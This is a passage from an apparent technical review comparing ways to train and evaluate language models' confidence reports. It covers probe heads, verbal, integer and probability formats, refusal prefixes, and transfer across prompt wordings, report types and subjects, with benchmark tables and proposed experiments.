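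One reason for the limited transfer may be that heads rely heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. On complete test sets, these heads usually did as well as heads that read the model's own hidden states. The two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a question's difficulty for one model helped predict whether the other would answer it correctly. On questions where only one model was right, reading the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. These heads read only the question, so the advantage could be larger for a head that also reads the answer.

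Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small effect with two models trained on different text. The first model's average score was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the second model got right. The second model's average scores on the same two sets of questions were 0.409 and 0.477.

A separate head also has to keep working when its model changes. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, trained confidence reports on early saved versions of a model and tested them on later versions that knew more. In early experiments, they found it crucial to use the model's existing language-modelling head instead of moving a separate confidence head to the later version, probably because the existing head continues to train with the model, while the separate head was trained on the old hidden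 states. This is direct but preliminary evidence against separate heads for one kind of transfer. A developer who updates a model should at least retest its separate head, and probably retrain it.

### What the model and its users cannot see

Unlike a written confidence, a head's score doesn't become part of the text that the model processes at the next step. If the head outputs 0.40 and the user asks why the confidence is so low, the model has no record of the number or of the calculation behind it. It can write a plausible explanation, but nothing connects that explanation to the score. The score also can't affect whether the model hedges or checks its work.

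Software can insert the head's confidence score into the conversation, for example as "Confidence: 0.40". The model can then respond to the number, but it still has no access to the reasons for it. A head can benefit from reasoning that the model writes beforehand, because the hidden state at the last token depends on that text, but the head can't reason further itself.

Training or running a head also requires access to the model's hidden states. The company that runs a model can provide the head's score to customers, but a customer who only sends prompts and receives text can't add a head. For such customers, Alves and Vermeersch propose a separate classifier that reads the context, question and answer as text. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the head. The answer's average log-probability also had an AUROC of 0.80, but many services don't provide it.

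### Why the wording of the input still matters

A head has no wording of its own, so nobody has to choose between "likely" and "probable" or decide how to read a number. But the hidden state comes from the input text, and a different wording produces a different hidden state. If a paraphrase changes the standardized hidden state from **z** to **z′**, the sum inside the logistic formula changes by

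$$\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

A change in the hidden state leaves the score the same only if its effects cancel out in this weighted sum. If a paraphrase of the question lowers the sum from 1.6 to 0, the confidence drops from 0.83 to 0.50. Training on a single prompt template does not train the head to ignore such changes. The wording of the answer can also affect the score. A head trained on the last token of "Canberra" may receive an unfamiliar hidden state if the model adds a friendly closing sentence.

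Mahaut and colleagues tested the heads on about eight paraphrases of each statement. The heads' overall ability to separate true statements from false ones barely changed between wordings, and many individual scores were stable. But for some facts the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who checks only the average performance on each wording would miss this variation. Heads trained on English statements also worked on translations, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.73 to 0.91 for French and 0.61 to 0.91 for Polish.

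The head's score should depend partly on the prompt, because extra text can change the model's chance of being right. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the head gave a score of 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, it gave 78%, although its training had included no such articles. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised the score and irrelevant ones lowered it, but hints with faulty reasoning also raised it somewhat.

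## Comparing formats trained on the same data

A fair comparison of report formats changes only the format. No published comparison fully does this. In the closest ones, finer scales rank answers better, partly just because they have more levels. The calibration results in these comparisons depend heavily on how the evaluator converts words into numbers.

### What has to stay the same

Each format should be tested with the same model, training questions, labels, amount of training and information available at the time of the report. A number that follows a written analysis can draw on that analysis, while a head that reads only the question can't, so a gap between them may be due entirely to the analysis rather than the format.

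The answers should match too. This is hard to arrange with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's answers along with its reports.

The evaluator also needs to score all the reports the same way. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the measurement method can change which confidence signal looks better, even for the same answers. This may explain some conflicting results from untrained models. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities were better for less common questions.

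For reports with two options, software can put words, special tokens and heads on the same footing by reading probabilities instead of text. If **u** is a token's output vector and **h** is the final hidden state, the score for a yes-or-no report is

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \sigma\big((\mathbf{u}_{\text{Yes}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{No}})^\top \mathbf{h}\big)$$

A choice between two answer words is equivalent to a logistic head whose weights are the difference between the words' output vectors. The same is true of a pair of special tokens. If these two formats and a separate logistic head use the same hidden state and are trained on the same labels, they differ only in their starting weights, which parts of the model training can change, and whether a token appears in the text.

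Five experiments come fairly close to these conditions. Two of them used models that are now outdated. Lin and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, and *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 2.

| Experiment | Formats | Kept the same | Still different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Words, integers, probabilities | Model, questions, labels, reward | Answers, number of levels |
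| Yang and colleagues | Numeric and verbal prefixes | Model, questions, labels | Answers, wording of the prefix |
| Lin and colleagues | Percentages, arbitrary names | Model, questions, labels, answers | Number of levels |
| Li and colleagues | Number tokens, separate classifier | Model, questions, labels | Whether the model itself trains |
| Damani and colleagues | Written number, separate classifier | Starting model, questions | Answers, training method, written analysis |

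### Words, integers and probabilities under one reward

Wang and colleagues ran the most recent of these experiments, published in September 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with RLCR, using three confidence formats: low, medium or high; an integer from 0 to 9; and a probability with two decimals. They then repeated the training after CalibSFT, the supervised stage that teaches the model to use the whole scale. In that stage they used the same data for every format and changed only how they wrote each confidence target, with probabilities in steps of 0.05 or 0.01.

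The models were tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones, which were unlike the training problems. In each cell below, the first figure is for RLCR alone and the second for CalibSFT followed by RLCR.

| Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.177 → 0.159 | 0.736 → 0.796 | 0.241 → 0.203 | 0.642 → 0.677 |
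| Integers, 0 to 9 | 0.147 → 0.141 | 0.790 → 0.841 | 0.263 → 0.167 | 0.670 → 0.694 |
| Probabilities, steps of 0.05 | 0.141 → 0.121 | 0.818 → 0.861 | 0.328 → 0.193 | 0.687 → 0.712 |
| Probabilities, steps of 0.01 | 0.141 → 0.086 | 0.818 → 0.863 | 0.328 → 0.182 | 0.687 → 0.713 |

The two probability rows have identical figures for RLCR alone, apparently because they describe the same run. The prompt asks for two decimals in both cases, and the step size affects only the CalibSFT targets. The results for RLCR alone therefore cover three formats, not four.

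Finer formats ranked answers better on both groups of benchmarks, with and without CalibSFT. Calibration did not consistently improve or worsen with finer formats. On the general benchmarks, words had the lowest ECE under RLCR alone, but after CalibSFT they had the highest and integers had the lowest.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the two-decimal version with three random seeds, the standard deviation of its AUROC was at most 0.007, less than the gaps between words, integers and probabilities. ECE seems less stable. On the general benchmarks, RLCR alone had an ECE of 0.312 in their main results but 0.328 in this comparison, for what appears to be the same setup. The 0.015 lead in ECE that integers had over the finest probabilities after CalibSFT could therefore be chance.

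The step size barely affected ranking. It had a larger effect on ECE on mathematics (0.121 against 0.086). Rounding to the nearest 0.05 moves a report by at most 0.025, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and the two runs probably learned somewhat different reports.

### How the words became numbers

To calculate ECE, Wang and colleagues gave the words low, medium and high the values 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. They divided the integers by 9, so a 9 counts as complete certainty. A model that reports in words therefore can't have a confidence above 0.75.

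This cap limits how far an overconfident model's reported confidence can exceed its accuracy. With RLCR alone, the probability version got about 44% of the general questions right. If a model with that accuracy always gave its highest possible report, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 0.56 with integers or probabilities, but by only 0.31 with words. The word reports would be no better at identifying which answers were wrong.

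The chosen values also differ from the midpoints of the ranges the words stand for. In the training targets, "high" covers everything from 2/3 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.83. Scoring the words at their midpoints would raise every "high" by 0.083 and lower every "low" by the same amount. If the model had answered "high" every time and been overconfident on every benchmark, its ECE would rise from 0.241 to 0.324, almost the same as the 0.328 for probabilities. If the model were overconfident with all three words, "high" would need to be only about 27 percentage points more common than "low" to erase the lead over integers.

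On easy questions, the cap has the opposite effect. The probability version solved about 95% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. A model that accurate would have an ECE of 0.20 if it always answered "high", even though no other word would be closer to its actual accuracy. This may explain some of the words' high ECE on mathematics.

The low ECE of confidence reports in words on unfamiliar questions is therefore weak evidence that words transfer better. A stronger test would use one set of graded answers to fit a value for each word, integer and probability, then compare the formats on another set.

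### How much of the ranking gap comes from coarseness

The values assigned to the words don't affect AUROC, as long as their order is right, but the number of categories does. According to the formula for coarse reports, grouping evenly spread chances into *K* equal categories removes 1/*K*² of the AUROC's excess over 0.5, so three words used equally often would keep eight ninths of it.

Treating the two-decimal probabilities as an exact report gives a rough estimate of what the words should lose:

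| Test questions | Training | Actual gap, probabilities minus words | Gap expected from three equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR alone | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| General | RLCR alone | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Mathematics | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| General | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.036 | 0.024 |

On this estimate, coarseness explains a little under half of the gap with RLCR alone and about 60% to 66% of it after CalibSFT.

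The three-word scale could explain more of the gaps if the model used the words unevenly. The fraction of the excess lost is then the sum of the cubes of the three words' shares. If a model chose "high" for 60% of its answers, "medium" for 30% and "low" for 10%, the fraction would be 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ = 0.244, for a loss of 0.078 on mathematics and 0.046 on the general benchmarks. These losses nearly equal the gaps for RLCR alone. CalibSFT encourages more even use of the scale, and a split of 50%, 30% and 20% would account for most of the gaps that remain after it.

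The probabilities weren't an exact report either. With RLCR alone, the model used the equivalent of only about seven equally common values, although the format allowed 101. Ten integers could in principle carry as much information, yet their AUROC was lower by 0.028 on mathematics and 0.017 on the general benchmarks. This may be because the integers are too coarse near the top of the scale. A model that is usually confident can distinguish between probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, but all three round to the integer 9.

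These calculations show that the AUROC results provide little evidence that the model learned better in some formats than in others, though they don't prove that it learned equally well in all of them.

### A number or a phrase before the answer

Yang and colleagues compared how self-reports in numbers and in words affect when a model declines to answer. They sampled ten answers from LLaMA2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions. If at least one answer was correct, they treated the question as known and trained the model to answer it correctly. Otherwise, they trained it to apologize and decline.

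Two other versions divided questions into known and unknown in the same way but put a statement of confidence before each known answer. One gave confidence as the percentage of samples that were correct, as in "I'm about 90% confident", and the other used phrases such as "I'm absolutely certain". In both, the response to unknown questions was still the plain apology.

The evaluation has three main measures. Prudence looks at questions that neither the original model nor the trained model answers correctly, and gives the share that the trained model declines. Over-caution is the share of questions the original model got right that the trained model declines. The honesty score averages prudence with the complement of over-caution:

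$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-caution}\big)$$

A model that never declines has a prudence of 0 and an over-caution of 0, so its honesty score is 50%. Accuracy is a separate measure, in which a response is correct if it contains the right answer, even if the model also expresses doubt.

| Test set | Measure | Refusal only | Numeric prefix | Verbal prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
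| TriviaQA | Honesty | 68.9% | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| TriviaQA | Over-caution | 9.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| TriviaQA | Accuracy | 71.3% | 69.8% | 73.3% |
| Non-AmbigQA | Honesty | 60.6% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Non-AmbigQA | Over-caution | 9.8% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Non-AmbigQA | Accuracy | 47.5% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| PUQA | Prudence | 34.2% | 87.3% | 79.9% |
| PKQA | Over-caution | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| PKQA | Accuracy | 95.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |

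The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the other three sets were not used in training. Non-AmbigQA contains factual questions with clear answers. PUQA has 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023 that the model could not have learned about, and PKQA has 1,000 questions that the model could very likely answer.

The numeric and word prefixes had similar honesty scores, with the numeric version slightly ahead on TriviaQA and the word version slightly ahead on Non-AmbigQA. On both sets, the version that declined more of the unknown questions also declined more of the known ones. The numeric version also declined more on both PUQA and PKQA. This looks more like a shift in how readily the model declines than a better sense of what it knows. The word version had a more consistent advantage in accuracy, of 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

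Both prefixes beat plain refusal on honesty, but that comparison doesn't isolate the format, because the prefixes also teach the model how often its samples were right. Another version, with no stated confidence, suggests that this information improves honesty. It was trained on all ten samples for each question, with an apology in place of each wrong answer, and had the highest honesty, at 75.9% on TriviaQA and 70.2% on Non-AmbigQA. However, it also had ten times as many training examples, and its over-caution on Non-AmbigQA was 24.4%.

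Yang and colleagues compared how the two prefixes affect answering and declining. They didn't measure whether the stated confidence was calibrated, so their experiment doesn't show whether "90%" or "absolutely certain" is the more accurate report.

### Percentages and arbitrary names on arithmetic

The experiment by Lin and colleagues compared every format on the same answers, an advantage that most later experiments lack. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task, and divided the tasks by features such as the number of digits. They collected GPT-3's answers before any confidence training and held them fixed. They then expressed the same accuracy labels as percentages and as five categories.

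The published results for "words" used meaningless names, such as "john" and "sam", which had worked slightly better than ordered categories. The experiment therefore compares numbers with five labels that had no earlier connection to confidence.

They trained on addition and subtraction, then tested on multiplication and division and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208. They also ran a version trained on multiplication and division. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

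| Training → test | Percentages | Names | Probability of "True" | Untrained answer probability | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract → several answers | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.341 |
| Add/subtract → multiply/divide | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.104 | 0.153 |
| Multiply/divide → add/subtract | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Multiply/divide → several answers | 0.363 | 0.305 | 0.439 | 0.374 | 0.401 |

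The constant is a single confidence value, chosen to score best on the training questions. Names beat percentages in three of the four tests, but the largest gap was in the first test, where percentages scored better. On multiplication and division, the trained percentages did no better than the constant. The probability that GPT-3 had assigned to its own answer before training beat every trained report on that test. It also scored best on addition and subtraction.

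The difficulty of the test questions probably affected these results more than the format did. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the addition and subtraction tasks and 65% on the questions with several answers, so a model moving from the first to the second had to raise its confidence sharply to be well calibrated. After training on multiplication and division, where success rates above 50% were rare, every format did worse on the questions with several answers, except the untrained probability, which couldn't change. Lin and colleagues also suspected that the model would write a percentage only if that exact percentage had appeared in training. If so, a scale with 101 values may have far fewer in practice.

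Coarseness can't explain the large gap in the first test. Rounding evenly spread chances to five categories adds only about 0.003 to the Brier score, while the gap was 0.070. Averaging over the probabilities of the possible reports, instead of taking the most probable one, lowered the score from 0.290 to 0.260 for names and from 0.220 to 0.215 for percentages. This recovered some of the information lost in choosing a single name, but percentages still did better.

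The "True" column is a less fair comparison. Its labels differ, and Lin and colleagues could stop training on percentages and names before the model overfitted, but had no equivalent check for the true-or-false version. They suggest that overfitting caused that version's poor scores on questions with several answers.

### Written confidence against a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues compared the confidence number that an RLCR-trained model writes with classifiers trained to judge a model's answers. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers only. They then trained a second copy of the original Qwen2.5-7B to read each problem and solution and predict whether the answer was right. Another classifier, a linear head on the first model's final layer, needed less compute. All of these trained on HotpotQA, and the tests included six datasets not used in training.

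| Source of the confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, unfamiliar | Brier score, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR's written number | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Linear head | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but lost much more of its ranking ability on unfamiliar data. It also lost much more after training on mathematics, where it ranked answers better than RLCR on familiar data (0.78 against 0.67) but worse on unfamiliar datasets (0.55 against 0.60).

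This is good evidence that RLCR as a whole transfers better than this classifier, but the written number may not be the reason. The two systems judged different models' answers, and RLCR trained its reports on answers that kept changing as the model improved. RLCR's model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number.

The analysis seems to matter a great deal. When Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip it, the model's Brier score and ECE on unfamiliar datasets both rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The classifier scored 0.27 and 0.24, so RLCR lost almost all of its advantage on these two measures, though the unfamiliar format may again explain some of this.

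Li and colleagues made a tighter comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared their usual LoRA training with training a separate linear classifier on the last hidden state of the frozen model. The classifier had the same shape as the language-modelling head, with one output for each token in the vocabulary. Its weights started either at random or as a copy of the model's own token vectors. The figures below for unfamiliar data are averages over four datasets.

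| Version | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number tokens, model trained | 0.738 | 0.041 | 0.658 | 0.125 |
| Classifier, copied start | 0.736 | 0.058 | 0.636 | 0.149 |
| Classifier, random start | 0.682 | 0.087 | 0.596 | 0.228 |

The number tokens and the copied classifier ranked HotpotQA answers almost equally well. The gap between them on unfamiliar data comes from training the model's internal layers, and a head combined with LoRA could have the same benefit.

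The two classifiers differ only in their starting weights, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the benefit of what the model had already learned about number tokens. The classifier that started with copied weights did better on every dataset. However, a classifier with 101 possible numbers and a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates has about 414,000 output weights to learn, and Li and colleagues usually train on 2,000 examples. An ordinary head with a single output has only about 4,100 weights, so starting from random weights might harm its performance much less.

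A head can also be better calibrated than a written probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a head that read a forecasting model's hidden states had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probability the model wrote. On questions from an unfamiliar sports source, the ECEs were 0.064 and 0.178. The head was trained separately on whether the finished model's forecasts were correct, which gave it an advantage unrelated to its format.

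The largest differences come from comparing a trained head with an untrained written report. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 for untrained written numbers to 0.73 for a trained head with LoRA, and notes that the two differ in both training and format. The paper also says Kadavath and colleagues showed that a head works better than training a model to write its confidence, which overstates what their early experiments showed.

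### Special tokens against ordinary words

No published experiment appears to have compared a special token with an ordinary word trained on the same labels. Self-REF's baselines, for example, included a fine-tuned model's answer probabilities but not a trained pair of words. The closest test for heads is the 2024 comparison by Kapoor and colleagues, but its word-like options also came with an explicit question about correctness.

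Like a special token, an arbitrary name such as "john" has no prior meaning as a confidence level, so a model has to learn it from scratch. Lin and colleagues found that such names did about as well as ordered words. This is some evidence of how much a word's meaning matters, but it doesn't show how hard it is to introduce a new token. A name already has a vector that the model can process and a reasonable chance of appearing in text, and a new token has neither.

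A direct test would require only one set of graded answers and four versions of the same model, each trained on that set with LoRA and asked the same question about whether an answer is correct. One version would answer "Yes" or "No", and another would use a single-output head at the same position. The other two would answer with a pair of new special tokens, initialized from the average token vector in one version and from copies of the vectors for "Yes" and "No" in the other. If the version with copied vectors did as well as the "Yes"/"No" version and the version with average vectors did worse, the cause would be the lost meaning of the words. If both special-token versions did worse than the "Yes"/"No" version, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of training new tokens.

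## Testing the report on new wordings, kinds of report and subjects

A trained report can do well on held-out questions and still fail when a user words the request differently, asks for another kind of judgement or moves to another subject. A tester can show the results in a grid, with a column for each of these changes and a row for each training condition, such as training on numbers, on yes-or-no answers or on both.

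A few experiments cover parts of this grid. Steyvers and colleagues trained two kinds of report and tested each on the other. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained yes-or-no reports and tested them with a request not used in training. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* and Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, applied trained heads to new datasets. A dash marks a combination the experiment did not cover.

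| Trained on | New wording | New kind of report | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number for one answer (Steyvers and colleagues) | – | No reliable gain | Better ranking, mixed calibration |
| Choosing the surer of two questions (Steyvers and colleagues) | – | No gain | Better ranking |
| Both of these (Steyvers and colleagues) | – | – | Better still for one model, mixed for the other |
| Yes or no (Park and colleagues) | Somewhat better ranking in three other languages | Better agreement | Better ranking on similar trivia |
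| A head's score (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*) | – | – | Follows consistency more than accuracy |
| A head's score, trained in two stages (Ni and colleagues) | – | – | Better ranking |

### New wordings

The problem can be large in models that have not been trained to self-report. An October 2026 audit, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of asking for confidence on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

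| Requests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

A correlation of 1 means the answers rank in the same order under two requests, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The audit's preset minimum for treating the reports as one stable measurement was 0.60.

The stated confidences varied little, with 87% of them at 90 or higher, which limited how strongly they could correlate with anything. The requests also differ in more than their wording, so the result is partly a test of new kinds of report. But the models' choices were inconsistent with their stated confidence. Answering with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above two thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer, yet the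 models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

Wording also affects scores computed from token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four datasets. The score, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as their scores. A threshold chosen under one prompt could therefore accept or reject far too many answers under the other.

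Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it changed the AUROC gap between written confidence and the token score by 0.17, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's changed the gap by about 0.02. The token score here is the probability of an answer, not of a trained confidence token. But the probability of a "Yes" or a special token also depends on the preceding text, so it should be tested with the same prompt changes.

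Written confidence also depended on the wording of the answer. On TriviaQA, the models gave a correct answer 0.114 more confidence when it used the dataset's main spelling than when it used another accepted form. Across all four datasets, they gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones.

Trained heads held up better in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested ten confidence methods with ten wordings of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It compared scores only where the answers had the same meaning, to isolate the effect of the prompt. It also measured how much more scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

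| Method | Variation across prompts, SciQ | Variation across prompts, PopQA | Response to meaning, SciQ | Response to meaning, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head that reads the question | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained head that reads the answer | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Untrained probability of "True" | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Untrained written confidence | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

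Variation is the average standard deviation of the score across prompts. A score that is 0.70 for half of the prompts and 0.92 for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the score from the head that reads the answer can still cross a threshold when the prompt changes. This agrees with the paraphrase test by Mahaut and colleagues, in which average performance was stable but some individual scores were not.

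Low variation is not enough, because a score that is always 0.9 doesn't vary at all. Untrained written confidence barely varied on PopQA, but its ECE was 0.61. A head that reads only the question can't respond to the answer, but it can still rank answers well. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that reflects only the difficulty of each question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83. That matches the 5/6 calculated earlier for a report that gives the exact chance of being right, when those chances are evenly spread.

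None of these three experiments trained a model to write its confidence and then reworded the request. They measure the instability that training needs to reduce, but not how much remains afterwards or whether training on many wordings helps.

### A number for one question, or the surer of two

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two kinds of report. In one, the model answers a question and gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the other, it sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to get right, and then answers both. If both reports draw on the same internal estimate, training one should improve the other.

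The labels for both came from ten sampled answers per question. For numbers, the targets were the accuracy-corrected agreement labels described earlier, plus a little random noise. For comparisons, the target was the question whose samples agreed more. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. The main transfer tests used unfamiliar questions from TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical) and LegalBench (legal).

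These are the averages over the three unfamiliar sets for GPT-4.1-mini. The two comparison scores measure how often the model picks the question with the more consistent samples and, when it gets only one of the two questions right, how often it picks that one. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Trained on | AUROC of numbers | ECE of numbers | Picks the more consistent | Picks the one it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
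| Neither | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Numbers | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Training on comparisons did not make the model's numerical confidence better calibrated or better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The calibration result is unsurprising, since comparison training contains no numbers to calibrate. The ranking result is more informative, because a model that had become better at judging what it knows should have given its right answers higher confidence relative to its wrong ones.

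In the other direction, the result depends on the measure. Training on numbers slightly lowered the model's ability to pick the more consistent question, by 0.02 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.04). Its ability to pick the question it gets right rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on medical questions and fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA. Steyvers and colleagues estimate the overall change as 0.00, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.03. They conclude that the model learns the two judgements as separate routines.

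The two reports also differ in timing, since the model gives the number after answering but makes the comparison before answering either question. Some of the failure to transfer may come from moving between judging an answer and predicting one.

Joint training gave GPT-4.1-mini the best average on all four measures, though part of the gain may come from more training data, since joint training combines the two sets of examples. Llama benefited less consistently. Compared with training on one kind of report, joint training raised the AUROC of Llama's numbers by 0.03 and lowered their ECE by 0.03, but its score for picking the more consistent question fell from 0.69 to 0.66. A developer who needs both reports should train on both, then check that neither has become worse.

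### From yes or no to "I don't know"

Park and colleagues found more transfer between two reports that are more similar. They asked Qwen2.5 models a trivia question in one conversation and "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in another. A model earned one point for a correct answer and another for saying "Yes" if its answer was correct or "No" if it was wrong.

Their method, ESMA, is an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on both conversations. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

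$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where *θ* is the model's weights, *N* is the number of copies, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy *i*, $\hat{F}_i$ is its score relative to the other copies, and *α* sets the size of the step.

The main measure is *d′*, which shows how well "Yes" and "No" separate right answers from wrong ones:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

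*H* is the share of right answers for which the model says "Yes", *F* is the corresponding share of wrong answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If *H* is 80% and *F* is 40%, *d′* is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. A model that says "Yes" equally often for right and wrong answers scores 0. On TriviaQA, training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's *d′* from 0.29 to 1.02 and its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.75.

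To test transfer, the researchers dropped the separate question and added an instruction to the trivia prompt, never used in training, to return "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They counted "I don't know" as a "No" and any other response as a "Yes", then measured how well these labels agreed with correctness. A stricter measure requires three things to match: whether the model's ordinary answer is right, its earlier "Yes" or "No", and its behaviour under the new prompt.

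| Qwen2.5 model | Agreement, before → after | Three-way agreement, before → after | Three-way agreement from a fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 52.3% → 64.6% | 31.5% → 45.9% | 58.1% |
| 3B | 59.9% → 78.1% | 28.9% → 59.7% | 51.2% |
| 7B | 60.1% → 66.8% | 34.9% → 55.5% | 60.7% |

The last column gives the score a model with the trained model's accuracy would get by always claiming to know the answer, or always denying it, in both formats. Every trained model improved, but only the 3B model beat this baseline. A constant response can also score well on simple agreement. The untrained 3B model answered 35.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored at least 64.3% by declining every one, which is more than it scored by judging each question. Training also raised that model's ordinary accuracy to 51.2%, which changes the agreement it can reach. The rise of 18 percentage points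 is therefore good evidence that the new behaviour carried over to another prompt, but it doesn't measure how much better the model recognizes what it knows.

The training method made a large difference even with the format held constant. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, brought the 3B model's *d′* to 0.87, close to ESMA's 1.02, but the model's agreement under the new prompt rose only to 65.1%. PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, left agreement almost unchanged at 59.9%. On the 1.5B model, agreement was 55.1% with GRPO and 64.6% with ESMA, even though ESMA slightly lowered accuracy, so ESMA's advantage doesn't depend on better answers.

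Transfer in the opposite direction failed. Park and colleagues trained a 1.5B base model to decline questions with R-Tuning. Average precision, the measure R-Tuning aims to improve, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%. But when they asked the model whether it knew each answer, its *d′* fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning it said "Yes" more often for answers it got wrong than for answers it got right. Its accuracy also fell by half, so the training had changed more than its self-reports. The calibration method of Kapoor and colleagues transferred a little. It reduced the 3B model's ECE from 0.733 to 0.021 but raised *d′* only from 0.29 to 0.41.

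They also gave the 1.5B model questions in languages it had not seen in training, which changes the wording of both the question and the request. *d′* rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. But in Chinese the trained model answered only 5.9% of the questions correctly, and its "Yes" or "No" matched correctness 8.4% of the time. It must have said "Yes" for at least 91% of the questions it got wrong, so the report was useless as a warning despite the small gain in *d′*.

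These results don't contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues. Answering "Do you know the answer?" and following "say if you don't know" require much the same judgement about one question, whereas giving a confidence number and choosing between two questions differ in scale, timing and task. The training methods also differ, and Park and colleagues' own comparison shows how much the method can matter.

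### New subjects

Earlier tests on new subjects gave mixed results. Self-REF lost part of its routing advantage on a broader exam. The tokens trained by Kapoor and colleagues ranked programming answers well, and finer scales still gave better rankings than coarser ones on unfamiliar benchmarks. The next question is what a report still measures when its ranking holds up on a new subject.

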